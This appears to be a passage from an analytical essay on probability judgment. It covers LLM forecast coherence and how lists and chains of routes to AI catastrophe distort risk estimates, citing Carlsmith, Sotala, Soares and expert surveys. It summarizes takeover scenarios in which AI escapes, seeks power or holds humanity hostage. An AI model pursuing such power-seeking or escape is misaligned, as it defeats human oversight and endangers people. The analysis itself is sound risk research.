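A model that sees all the parts of a question together might give them probabilities that add up. Jhang tested this with short descriptions of people, such as a keen birdwatcher named Tomasz. The models estimated the probability that Tomasz drives a truck, that he belongs to a birdwatching club, that he does both, and that he does at least one. They gave the four estimates either in separate sessions or in one answer.

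Jhang confirmed that four of the six model configurations gave "both" a higher probability, relative to that of its less likely part, in separate sessions. The difference was 2.3 to 3.4 points, less than the five points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect that mattered. A similar approach for questions with three exhaustive options let the model give all three probabilities in one answer, without requiring them to total 100%, and then rescaled them. This reduced the average error by only one or two points and did not reliably help the models pick the right option.

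A researcher can also ask a model for several guesses at the same number and average them. In a follow-up, Jhang gave four models word problems that require Bayes' theorem and compared four instructions. The average error was 5.1 points when a model gave one answer, 7.8 when it gave several guesses and 10.5 when it also gave each guess a weight. Telling the models to work through the arithmetic reduced the error to 0.8.

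Multiple guesses did help with another task, which presented the same facts as either success rates or failure rates. The gap between a model's answers to the two versions fell from 9.2 points with one answer to 0.2 with several unweighted guesses. The gap disappeared when the model worked through the arithmetic. Both tasks have a correct answer that a model can calculate, which is rarely true of a forecast.

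### Forecasts of real events

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested the coherence of forecasts by asking 15 models about the next day's return on real shares. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about each range, each combination of ranges, and their complements. This made 14 events, and they usually asked about one per session.

Their measure is the profit per dollar staked that someone could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities, as with the trader's subadditive stock bets. If the profit is 2%, the whole set of answers can be made coherent by changing each one by at most two points, and two points is the smallest limit that works.

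In one example, a model put two neighboring ranges at 40% and 38.3%, but the two together at 81.7%, 3.3 points more than their sum. Moving each of the three answers by 1.1 points makes them consistent, so the guaranteed profit is 1.1%.

The average figure ranged from 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, although the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Andrews and Sarkar note that Paleka and colleagues (2025), who had earlier checked models' forecasts against selected rules of probability, also found that coherence and accuracy are correlated.

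Most of the further tests used GPT-OSS-120B. It gave the same answer in all five repeats for 95% of questions, so random variation was not the main cause of its errors. Irrelevant remarks from the user, such as that a phone battery was at 70%, made its answers less coherent, as did a real news headline about the company. Asking for all 14 probabilities in one request almost eliminated the incoherence, but putting all ten of an item's questions in one request made no difference for Jev.

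Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead, and the average figure for these was between 0.7% and 0.8%. Researchers can therefore measure coherence long before anyone knows the outcome.

The results do not show whether dividing a forecast into parts inflates it, because the measure gives the size of the incoherence but not its direction. In the published example, the whole was larger than the sum of its parts. Each prompt listed the four ranges, as Li and colleagues' questions listed the three labels and the election questions named both candidates or parties. In all three studies, the model had the full set of possibilities or could easily infer it. None of the studies compared a broad phrase such as "natural causes" with a list of causes that the phrase might not bring to mind.

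## Lists of routes to AI catastrophe

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe rest mostly on judgment. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes them as experts' best guesses, with little empirical evidence behind them. People in the field call such a guess p(doom), but according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

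"AI catastrophe" is a vague, packed description, which many writers have unpacked by listing ways it could happen. Adding or otherwise combining the probabilities of these routes gives an estimate of the overall risk. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this kind of model disjunctive because any one of several conditions is enough to cause the disaster.

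If people judge AI catastrophe the way they judge causes of death, the probabilities they give to the separate routes should add up to more than the probability they give to catastrophe as a whole. Few of the best-known lists give a probability for each route, so they are of little use for checking this.

### What the lists contain

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree like the one for the car that will not start. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Six conditions must all hold for this to happen:

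- AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself;
- humans create a "seed AI" that is able to start this process;
- attempts to contain the AI fail;
- human attempts to make its goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The alternative routes are lower in the tree. For example, a seed AI could be a program with general intelligence, a specialist in AI research, or a copy of a human brain. Several branches end in a catch-all, such as "other seed AI". The part on goal safety covers three kinds of attempt to make the AI's goals safe. It lists five ways each could fail, such as a mistaken theory or interference by an adversary, and each failure can occur before or during the AI's self-improvement, which makes 30 entries.

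Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought many of the values were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They were also unsure which gate to draw in two places. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, but do not know whether any one would be enough or whether all four are necessary. Suppose that each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing. If one working measure is enough, goal safety has a 6% chance of failing, because all four measures must fail. If all four are necessary, the chance is 94%. This difference comes entirely from the structure of the tree, and it is larger than any error of human judgment in the experiments described so far.

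Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy later put illustrative probabilities on the six main conditions in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017). They set three to 100% and chose the others to represent the views of the researchers Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 90% | 40% |
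| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% |
| Product | 51% | 10% |

Baum and colleagues weighted the two views by how plausible they found each one and arrived at about 25%. They warn that this is probably too high, possibly by several orders of magnitude, because they had no justification for treating the other three conditions as certain. The tree's long lists of routes did not enter the calculation. The estimate is a stagewise product of the probabilities of steps that must all occur.

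Kaj Sotala, by contrast, uses lists to answer critics who say that arguments for AI risk depend on a long series of events. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes four ways in which AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity:

- **Hardware overhang:** computers become powerful long before anyone has the software to use that power, so a new program can suddenly run as thousands or millions of fast copies.
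- **Speed explosion:** machines design faster machines, which design still faster ones.
- **Intelligence explosion:** an AI designs a smarter AI, which does the same.
- **Gradual shift:** people hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, until it controls large parts of society.

Any of the four could be sufficient by itself, so blocking one would not make people safe.

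Sotala extended the argument in a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, and summarized it in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018). He argues that focusing on a single story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world, makes people overlook others and invites the fair criticism that the story has too many specific details to be likely. An AI might need only one dangerous skill, such as biological warfare, and its owners might release it voluntarily to make money.

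Sotala's summary table gives options for the AI's level of advantage, the source of its capabilities, how it becomes autonomous, and whether there is one AI or several. The most specific entries can be combined in 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 324 ways, although some combinations may make little sense. Sotala does not give probabilities for any of them. A reader who assigned just 0.1% to each combination would reach a total of 32%, yet few people can tell whether a detailed scenario deserves 0.1% or 0.01%.

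In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (2022) put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI) within our lifetimes at more than 90%, but gave no probabilities for individual routes. He listed things that must go right for humanity to survive. For example, at least one leading organization must have enough time to make its AI safe, researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. Survival requires everything to go right, so each possible failure is a route to ruin. By the complement rule, the probability of ruin is one minus the probability that everything goes right. That second probability is the product of the chances of meeting each requirement, given that the earlier ones were met. If ten requirements each had an 80% chance of being met and were independent,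 the chance of survival would be 11% and the chance of ruin 89%.

Soares does not calculate his figure in this way, and he accepts that the requirements are correlated, since a civilization competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the rest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity becomes competent enough to meet all ten requirements, and that otherwise it has an independent 50% chance of meeting each one. Each requirement then has a 55% chance of being met overall, and multiplying the ten chances together gives 0.25%. The actual chance of survival is just over 10%, because humanity meets all ten requirements whenever it is competent enough. Soares makes the same point when he says that listing more problems cannot push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence.

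The routes on the list are less deadly than they appear for two other reasons. Soares notes that some requirements can substitute for others. For example, a very good technical solution might make good management unnecessary. A commenter, titotal, also objected that the argument assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If the AI had only a 50% chance of winning, a 90% chance of some failure on the list would mean at most a 45% chance of ruin from it. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human reasoning is so limited that he expects such an AI to win. He cited a program that overtook 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself.

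More recent lists mostly serve other purposes. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) goes through scenarios because a measure that helps with one may make another worse. Restricting access to powerful models could prevent misuse but concentrate power in a few hands. Baum and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which strictly confining an AI makes it easier to contain but harder to teach human values. With Goertzel's figures, if confinement cut the chance of containment failing from 50% to 40% but raised the chance of unsafe goals from 40% to 60%, the risk would rise from 10% to 12%. Such comparisons depend on how the routes affect one another, which separate probabilities do not show.

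*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that most warnings of extinction are vague about how it would happen, and so maps routes step by step. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* illustrates each scenario with a story and gives it separate ratings for severity and for likelihood under certain background assumptions. Readers can use such ratings to rank scenarios but cannot add them up into a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, finds that analyses in this tradition are difficult to use directly for decisions such as which protective measures to fund first.

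### Adding routes that overlap

Suppose a forecaster gives five routes probabilities of 4%, 3%, 3%, 2% and 2%. Even if every figure is right, the probability of catastrophe by at least one of these routes depends on how they overlap.

Suppose a forecaster gives five routes to AI catastrophe probabilities of 4%, 3%, 3%, 2% and 2%. If the routes are mutually exclusive, the chance of catastrophe is the sum of these probabilities, 14%. If they are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 86.7%, so the chance of at least one is 13.3%. If the four less likely routes happen only when the 4% route also happens, the chance of catastrophe is 4%.

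Routes to AI catastrophe are probably neither mutually exclusive nor independent. Sotala stresses that his four ways an AI could gain an advantage can lead to one another. An AI that benefits from a hardware overhang could design faster machines and then a smarter successor. If this led to a catastrophe, that single event would count towards three of the four entries.

Routes can also depend on the same condition. In Barrett and Baum's tree, for instance, every route requires superintelligence to be possible. Suppose the forecaster's five routes all need a condition that has a 20% chance of holding, and are independent once it holds. If it does, the routes have chances of 20%, 15%, 15%, 10% and 10%, and the chance of at least one is 53%. Multiplying by 20% gives an overall chance of 10.6%.

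Overlap matters more when the probabilities are large. Routes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% add up to 140%, but the probability that at least one occurs is 81% if they are independent and 40% if they are nested.

Psychological inflation is a separate error that affects the five figures before anyone combines them. Suppose the forecaster's considered beliefs are 2%, 1.5%, 1.5%, 1% and 1%, and seeing each route named on its own has doubled each figure. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under both sets of figures.

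| How the routes are related | Figures as stated | Figures without the inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 14% | 7% |
| Independent | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| All need one condition with a 20% chance | 10.6% | 6.1% |
| Nested | 4% | 2% |

A forecaster who made both errors could report 14% when her beliefs imply 2%. An analyst can remove the overlap error by asking how often the routes would occur together, or by defining the routes so that each catastrophe belongs to only one, but neither step would undo the doubling.

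The distinction also affects what counts as evidence of inflation. Someone who puts the whole at 8% and the five routes at a total of 14% is being consistent if the routes overlap. Any figure for the whole from 4%, the probability of the likeliest route, to 14% would be coherent.

### Two wordings in the surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, came closest to testing the effect of wording. In 2022, some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Others estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. The median was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second.

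Any catastrophe that fits the second description also fits the first, so the second cannot be more probable. Naming the cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. In support theory, raising a judged probability from 5% to 10% requires a little more than twice as much support, if the support for the alternative stays the same.

The theory allows this result but does not predict it, because its inequalities let a single part have more support than the whole. The second question named only one route and left out the rest, so this is not unpacking in the usual sense. It is closer to the Linda result, where adding "or a realtor" lowered the support.

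Chance is a strong competing explanation. Only 149 people answered the broad question and 162 the narrower one. Most people answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few answers change. If half of all AI researchers would answer 5% or less to either question, the share giving such answers would typically differ by about six percentage points between random groups of these sizes. One group could easily have 53% and the other 47%, which would give medians of 5% and 10% even though the wording had no effect.

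The researchers may also have taken the second question to mean "if humans are unable to control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?" A higher answer to that question is reasonable, because the broad question doesn't assume that humans are unable to control AI.

The 2023 survey was much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the extinction question, including one limited to the next hundred years. The median answer to each was 5% or 10%. The broad question again had a median of 5%, with a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 respondents, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very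 high answers.

Every respondent also answered a similar question about the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. Grace and colleagues found that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. This range is more informative than the medians, because a median of 10% in the group with the 51.4% share would drop below 10% if two people in every hundred lowered their answers. The gap of nearly 14 points is more than chance would usually produce in groups of several hundred, so wording probably affected the answers. But the questions differed in more than whether they named a cause. For example, a time limit should lower the answer of anyone who reasons correctly.

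Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the whole survey because asking about extinction in this way makes the risk seem greater. Respondents may take the question as a hint that extinction is a serious possibility. But both wordings in the 2022 survey mentioned extinction, so this objection cannot explain why one produced a higher median than the other.

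### Scenarios that share 100%

A survey can avoid the overlap problem by assuming that AI has caused an existential catastrophe and asking how. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* put this question to 135 researchers who work on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other scenarios" option.

The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". These medians add up to less than 100%, which can happen even when each person's answers total 100%. The probability of a scenario is its share multiplied by the probability of a catastrophe, so someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and gives a scenario 12.5% of that is assigning it 2.5%. Adding more scenarios to the list would divide the 20% more finely without raising it.

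This keeps the list from inflating the total probability, but the list can still distort the share given to each scenario. As with the car that will not start, any excess that people give to the named scenarios comes out of the catch-all. Partition dependence predicts the similar medians for the five scenarios, but they would also be expected if the scenarios were about equally likely, or if respondents disagreed strongly about which was most likely. The researchers could have separated these explanations by giving half of the respondents a list with two scenarios merged. They also acknowledged that the scenarios were not clearly exclusive, so two people with the same beliefs might have put the same catastrophe under different headings.

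These experts gave "other scenarios" 20%, more than they gave any named scenario, so they did not treat the list as complete. That 20% may still be too low, just as the share mechanics gave to "all other problems" on the shorter tree was too low.

### Do lists remind people or mislead them?

The best argument for listing routes is that people overlook some of them. Someone who pictures AI catastrophe only as a superintelligence escaping from a laboratory may base their whole estimate on that scenario. Sotala's gradual takeover, in which companies and governments voluntarily hand control to AI, would add a possibility they had left out, like the forgotten hung jury. Most of the AI researchers in the surveys do not study catastrophes professionally, and their median estimates of 5% may reflect how few routes came to mind.

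Specialists who have read about these scenarios for years, however, learn little from seeing them listed, and a vivid story about each scenario may make it feel more likely, as happened to Tetlock's experts on Canada. Most people also give each route to AI catastrophe a low probability, so errors in these estimates are likely to inflate the total, as they could with the rare family sizes.

A published list also reflects what its writer wanted to explain. Sotala and Soares list ways that things could go wrong, which unpacks only one side of the question. A reader of Soares's post pointed out that it omits ways to avoid ruin, such as an early accident that prompts a huge safety effort, or AI that develops more slowly than expected. Support theory implies that unpacking these alternatives too would bring the estimate of catastrophe back down.

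Naming an unlikely example can lower a single judgment, as horses did in the question about hated pets, so a list doesn't always raise an estimate. A far-fetched scenario early in a list might lower a reader's estimate of catastrophe as a whole. Which of these effects is strongest for AI remains an empirical question.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these surveys tested unpacking directly. The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured how the event affected its audience's opinions about AI risk. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, far above the AI researchers' 5%. But the audience had chosen to attend, the question had an extra qualification, and people picked from ranges instead of writing a number, so the comparison is little help in judging the effect of any one of these differences.

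A direct test would define the catastrophe precisely, for example as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years because of AI, before 2100. Some weeks beforehand, participants would write down every way they could think of that this might happen. The researchers would then randomly assign them to four groups:

1. The first judges the probability of the catastrophe, with no list.
2. The second judges it in a single question that names six routes "or any other route".
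3. The third judges each of the six routes and "any other route" separately. Every catastrophe counts only under the route that started it, so the routes cannot overlap.
4. The fourth judges the catastrophe after reading an equally long list of ways that humanity could avoid it.

If the third group's total exceeded the first group's figure but the second group's figure did not, the inflation would come from adding separate judgments, not from the wording. If the second group's figure were also higher, the earlier notes would help explain why. An increase only among people who had not thought of the listed routes would suggest that the list reminded them of routes they had missed. An equal increase among people who had already written down all six would suggest that naming a route makes it seem more likely even to those who know about it. The fourth group would show whether a list of escapes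 lowers the figure as much as a list of routes raises it.

The groups would have to be much larger than those in 2022. Each would need about 385 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 40% to 50% in the share who answer 10% or more. Recruiting both AI researchers and specialists in catastrophic risk would show whether knowledge reduces the effect, but would double the number of people needed.

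Even this would not show which answer was closer to the truth. To find out, researchers would need smaller events whose outcomes would soon be known, such as whether AI will cause a certain kind of accident or security breach within six months. One group would judge each event as a whole, and another would judge the routes to it. Over many such questions, the researchers could compare both sets of forecasts with what happened. If forecasts without a list were consistently too low, and adding the routes corrected them, that would be evidence for using lists for catastrophe too. The evidence would be indirect, because people may forget different things when they imagine a security breach than when they imagine the end of civilization.

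## Chains of required steps: whether multiplying deflates as listing inflates

Adding up routes to a catastrophe can make an estimate too high because every route raises the total, while multiplying the chances of steps that must all occur can make it too low because every step lowers the product. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, called this second error the multiple-stage fallacy. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, people commit it when they list several stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability, and multiply them into a small number. The complaint is that this method can make almost any outcome look unlikely, including ones that went on to happen.

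In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, and six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

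Arbital gives three reasons for such errors:

- **Conditioning:** each probability should assume that the earlier stages went well. People forget this, or they remember it but change their view of the world too little.
- **Other routes:** an outcome can often happen without all the listed stages.
- **Moderate numbers:** people prefer probabilities near the middle, so a longer list gives a lower product. A motivated skeptic will be tempted to make the list longer.

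Yudkowsky considers the method "doomed" and advises people not to use it.

Silver's low figure may still have been reasonable, since Trump's nomination surprised many people. Arbital criticizes him only for underrating how strong a candidate would be after passing four stages. Replacing his 25% for the last two stages with the markets' 75% raises his estimate from 1.6% to 4.7%, which is still low.

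### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain of this kind in work on AI risk is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith asks whether "APS" systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's prospects, by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. The first two columns of the table give his six steps and their probabilities, and the last column is calculated from them.

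| Step | Chance, if all earlier steps happen | Chance that the chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 35% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 13% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 31% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7% |
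| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%. Carlsmith describes them as unstable. When he used low and high figures for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares agreed that the risk is at least 5% but thought that number much too low. Soares's own list of requirements for survival is a chain of the same kind.

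### The chain as a list of escapes

The last column of the table lists six ways the catastrophe can fail to happen. For example, the chain breaks at the third step if the first two steps happen and the third does not, which has a probability of 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 31%. The six ways are mutually exclusive because a chain can first break at only one step. Their probabilities add up to 94.9%, and the remaining 5.1% is the probability of the catastrophe.

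Any chain of required steps to an outcome can be rewritten this way as a list of routes to the opposite outcome. Carlsmith's steps lead to catastrophe, so in support theory's terms his chain unpacks the alternative to catastrophe, and the theory predicts that reading it will lower a person's judged probability of catastrophe. Soares's steps lead to survival, so his chain unpacks the alternative to survival, and the theory predicts that reading it will raise the judged probability of catastrophe.

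Suppose "catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" a support of 9, which gives a judged probability of 10%. If spelling out the six escapes multiplies the support for "no catastrophe" by 1.4, the judged probability falls to 1/13.6, or 7%. But the steps also describe the catastrophe in more detail, which may increase its support too. When Kramer described both sides of a question in detail, judgments hardly changed.

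Carlsmith tried to counter this framing. In an appendix, he restated the steps as successive ways catastrophe could be avoided, such as a 35% chance that building APS systems will not be possible and affordable, then a 20% chance that the incentives will be weak if it is. He also cut the six steps to three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Both versions agree with the original, but he deliberately made his figures consistent, and he says he had become used to thinking in terms of the six steps. A real test would require giving each version to different people.

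### Yes-or-no steps

Judging the escapes one by one would probably give probabilities that add up to too much, as it did for the search planners' five exits. Carlsmith instead judged a series of steps, each a yes-or-no question. Binary complementarity usually holds for such questions, so someone who gives the third step 40% should give its negation 60%. That may not be enough to keep the product of the steps from being too low.

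The conclusion does not follow, because complementary answers can both be wrong. Suppose that seven outcomes are possible, six escapes and a catastrophe, and that each has a support of 1 when a person considers it alone. If packing lost no support, the catastrophe would get 1/7, or 14%. At the first step, the person compares one escape with "the chain continues", which covers the catastrophe and the other five escapes. If this phrase has only 70% of their combined support, or 4.2, the step gets 4.2/5.2, or 81%, instead of 86%. The same loss at the next four steps produces 78%, 74%, 68% and 58%. The last step compares the catastrophe with a single escape and gets 50%. The six figures multiply to 9%, instead of 14%.

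If the same person judged the catastrophe directly, she would weigh its support of 1 against a packed "no catastrophe", whose support has fallen from 6 to 4.2, and would say 19%. The same loss of support thus puts the direct judgment above 14% and the chain below it, although her answers at every step are complementary.

The example assumes that only "the chain continues" loses support. In a real chain, the other side of a step is also packed. APS systems might not be affordable by 2070 because of a war, a ban or unexpectedly hard science, and "not affordable" includes all of these without listing them. If both sides of every step lost the same share of their support, the probability of each step would be correct, and so would the product. Support theory therefore allows the product to be too low but does not imply that it will be.

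### Ceilings and floors

Reluctance to state extreme probabilities is an easier way to get a low product. A critic of cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them, could divide the process into 100 steps, from signing the contract to waking up. If nobody will give any step more than 99%, the estimate for the whole cannot exceed 0.99^100, or about 37%, even if every step is really 99.9% certain and the chance of success is therefore about 90%.

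An advocate could instead list 100 independent ways that future scientists might recover a frozen person's mind. If nobody will give any of them less than 1%, the estimate that at least one works is at least 63%, even if each really has a 0.1% chance and the true figure is under 10%. The 37% and the 63% add up to 100% because one is the chance that none of 100 independent events, each with a probability of 1%, happens, and the other is the chance that at least one does.

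A chain can therefore make a disaster look more likely if its steps are the ones required for safety. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, gives the example of someone who estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligent AI one year at a time. For a distant year such as 2093, 99% seems reasonable because the person has no particular information about it. Using 99% for each of a hundred years implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Nobody would have chosen that figure directly, and it depends on dividing the century into years instead of decades.

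The noise model predicts a similar error even without deliberate caution. If d, the rate of misreading, is 5%, a step with a 95% chance gets an average judgment of 90.5%, and multiplying across six such steps gives 55% instead of 74%. A route with a 1% chance gets an average judgment of 5.9%, and adding across ten mutually exclusive routes gives 59% instead of 10%.

Lists seem more distorted than chains in these figures because the list's 59% assumes mutually exclusive routes, whose probabilities are simply added, so the errors accumulate in full. Ten steps of 99% each are more fairly compared with ten independent routes of 1% each. The chain then falls from 90% to 54% and the list rises from 10% to 46%, a shift of 36 points in both cases.

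This pull towards the middle has little effect on Carlsmith's estimate. Two of his steps are below 50%, so the pull raises them while it lowers the others. His figure for the last step is 95%, and the noise model cannot produce an average answer that high if d is above 5%. Correcting for the noise with d at this maximum changes the steps to 67%, 83%, 39%, 67%, 39% and 100%, and raises the product only from 5.1% to 5.6%. The model describes averages over many judgments and Carlsmith's figures are one person's considered opinions, so the correction is only a rough guide.

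A pull towards 50% cannot turn a belief above 50% into an answer of 40%. Critics who think Carlsmith's third and fifth steps are very likely therefore disagree with him about AI, and his method does not explain the disagreement. Reluctance to state extreme numbers matters most for long chains of nearly certain steps.

### Assuming that the earlier steps happened

Failing to condition each step properly on the earlier ones can affect any chain, whatever its numbers. Carlsmith lists this as a risk because people may find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier steps came true. Suppose that if the first four steps have happened, governments are weaker and AI is harder to control than he expects today. If that justifies raising the fifth step from 40% to 70%, the product rises from 5.1% to 9%. This changes the product far more than undoing the pull towards the middle at all six steps.

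Earlier steps do not always make later ones more likely. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to serve as warnings before AI does a trillion dollars of damage, and thinks the world might respond effectively after damage on that scale. An estimator who ignored these reactions would overestimate the chance of catastrophe.

Yudkowsky had used Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work as a particularly bad example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had tried to condition correctly, with each probability assuming that nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. His figure for the cryonics company going bankrupt, for instance, covered only cases in which society had not collapsed. He also gave a low probability to the risk that simulating a frozen person's brain would be too expensive, because a civilization that had got that far would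 have cheap computers.

Kaufman accepts that it is hard to put oneself in the position of having seen all the earlier steps happen, and that this is a reason to trust such estimates less. Harms goes further in his criticism of the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The blogger's chain has five steps:

- people build superintelligent AI (90%);
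- ordinary training does not make it safe (30%);
- better methods do not make it safe either (30%);
- people do not shut it down after a near miss (40%);
- it is able to defeat humanity (80%).

These probabilities multiply to 2.6%. The blogger said that each one assumed the earlier steps had happened. Harms thinks saying so does not protect against error, especially for someone who also takes an "outside view" of each step, judging it by general experience rather than the particular situation. By the fourth step, the estimator should be imagining a world in which both ordinary training and the best available methods have failed, and general experience is a poor guide to such a world.

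### Routes that the chain leaves out

Even if every probability is correct, their product is only the chance that this particular chain occurs. If the outcome can also happen in other ways, the product is a lower limit on its probability. Silver's forecast included a sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates in the fifth to avoid it. Dropping the sixth stage doubles the estimate from 1.6% to 3.1%.

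Carlsmith acknowledges that his estimate is a lower limit, because AI systems might seek power in ways that do not fit all six steps. For example, people might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He excludes catastrophes in which people use AI to harm others, because his subject is AI that seeks power for itself.

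Leaving out other routes to catastrophe can matter more than any error in the steps. Bentham's Bulldog gave 2.6% to his five steps but a separate 8% to catastrophes caused by misuse, so by his own figures the total risk from AI is above 2.6%. Harms adds that the five steps leave out a gradual loss of human control and a single hostile AI that holds humanity hostage while most others behave well.

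Leaving out a necessary step makes an estimate too high, as a missing input to an AND gate does in a fault tree.

### Judging the whole chain at once

These criticisms matter more because people often misjudge chains they haven't broken up. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between bets on colored marbles. Most chose a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting it back each time (a 48% chance), over a bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red (a 50% chance). Most also chose the single draw over a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, again putting each marble back (a 52% chance).

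People thus seemed to overestimate the probability of a chain and underestimate that of a list of routes. Combining someone's separate estimates has the opposite effect, since multiplying them gives too low a figure for the chain and adding them gives too high a figure for the list. Anchoring on the 90% or the 10% would explain both choices.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied a more extreme error, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. People told that Linda was outspoken and socially conscious tended to rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers tested people with three levels of statistical training on Linda and a similar character,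 Bill. In all 12 comparisons, people on average ranked the combination as more probable than its less likely part.

Tversky and Kahneman give two explanations. Linda resembles a feminist, so adding feminism makes the description fit her better. A specific category can also be easier to bring to mind than the broader one that contains it. When students had a minute to list seven-letter words of a given form, they produced an average of 6.4 ending in "ing" but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, though the second category includes every word in the first.

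The error does not appear with every story. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked 1,032 people how many out of 100 people like Linda fit a description, and asked the same about James, a rebellious college dropout from an artistic family. Each person judged only one description of each character.

| Description | Linda | James |
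|---|---|---|
| Unlikely part (bank teller; Republican) | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Likely part (feminist; artist) | 58.4 | 36.2 |
| Both together | 18.8 | 15.2 |

The combination was rated nearly twice as likely as its unlikely part for Linda, but slightly less likely than that part for James. The wording "and are", which rules out reading "and" as "or", made no difference. Both combinations were rated much higher than the product of their parts, which is 5.8 for Linda and 6.7 for James. These products are not necessarily correct, because the two parts may be related. But the correct answer for Linda cannot exceed the figure for bank tellers, so by the respondents' own estimates, judging the whole at once gave a number about twice too high or more.

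A detailed story about an AI takeover can seem more likely than its steps allow. A reader who finds the whole story convincing may never ask how likely each step is. Bentham's Bulldog defended his method by citing the conjunction fallacy, saying that people often fail to multiply the many probabilities an argument requires, so errors are possible in both directions.

### The case for multiplying

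The objections concern how people choose the steps and estimate their probabilities, not the product rule. Carlsmith adds that a bias in one method does not show that another is better. Compressing an argument into few steps, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how much has to be true, and some outcomes do have many requirements.

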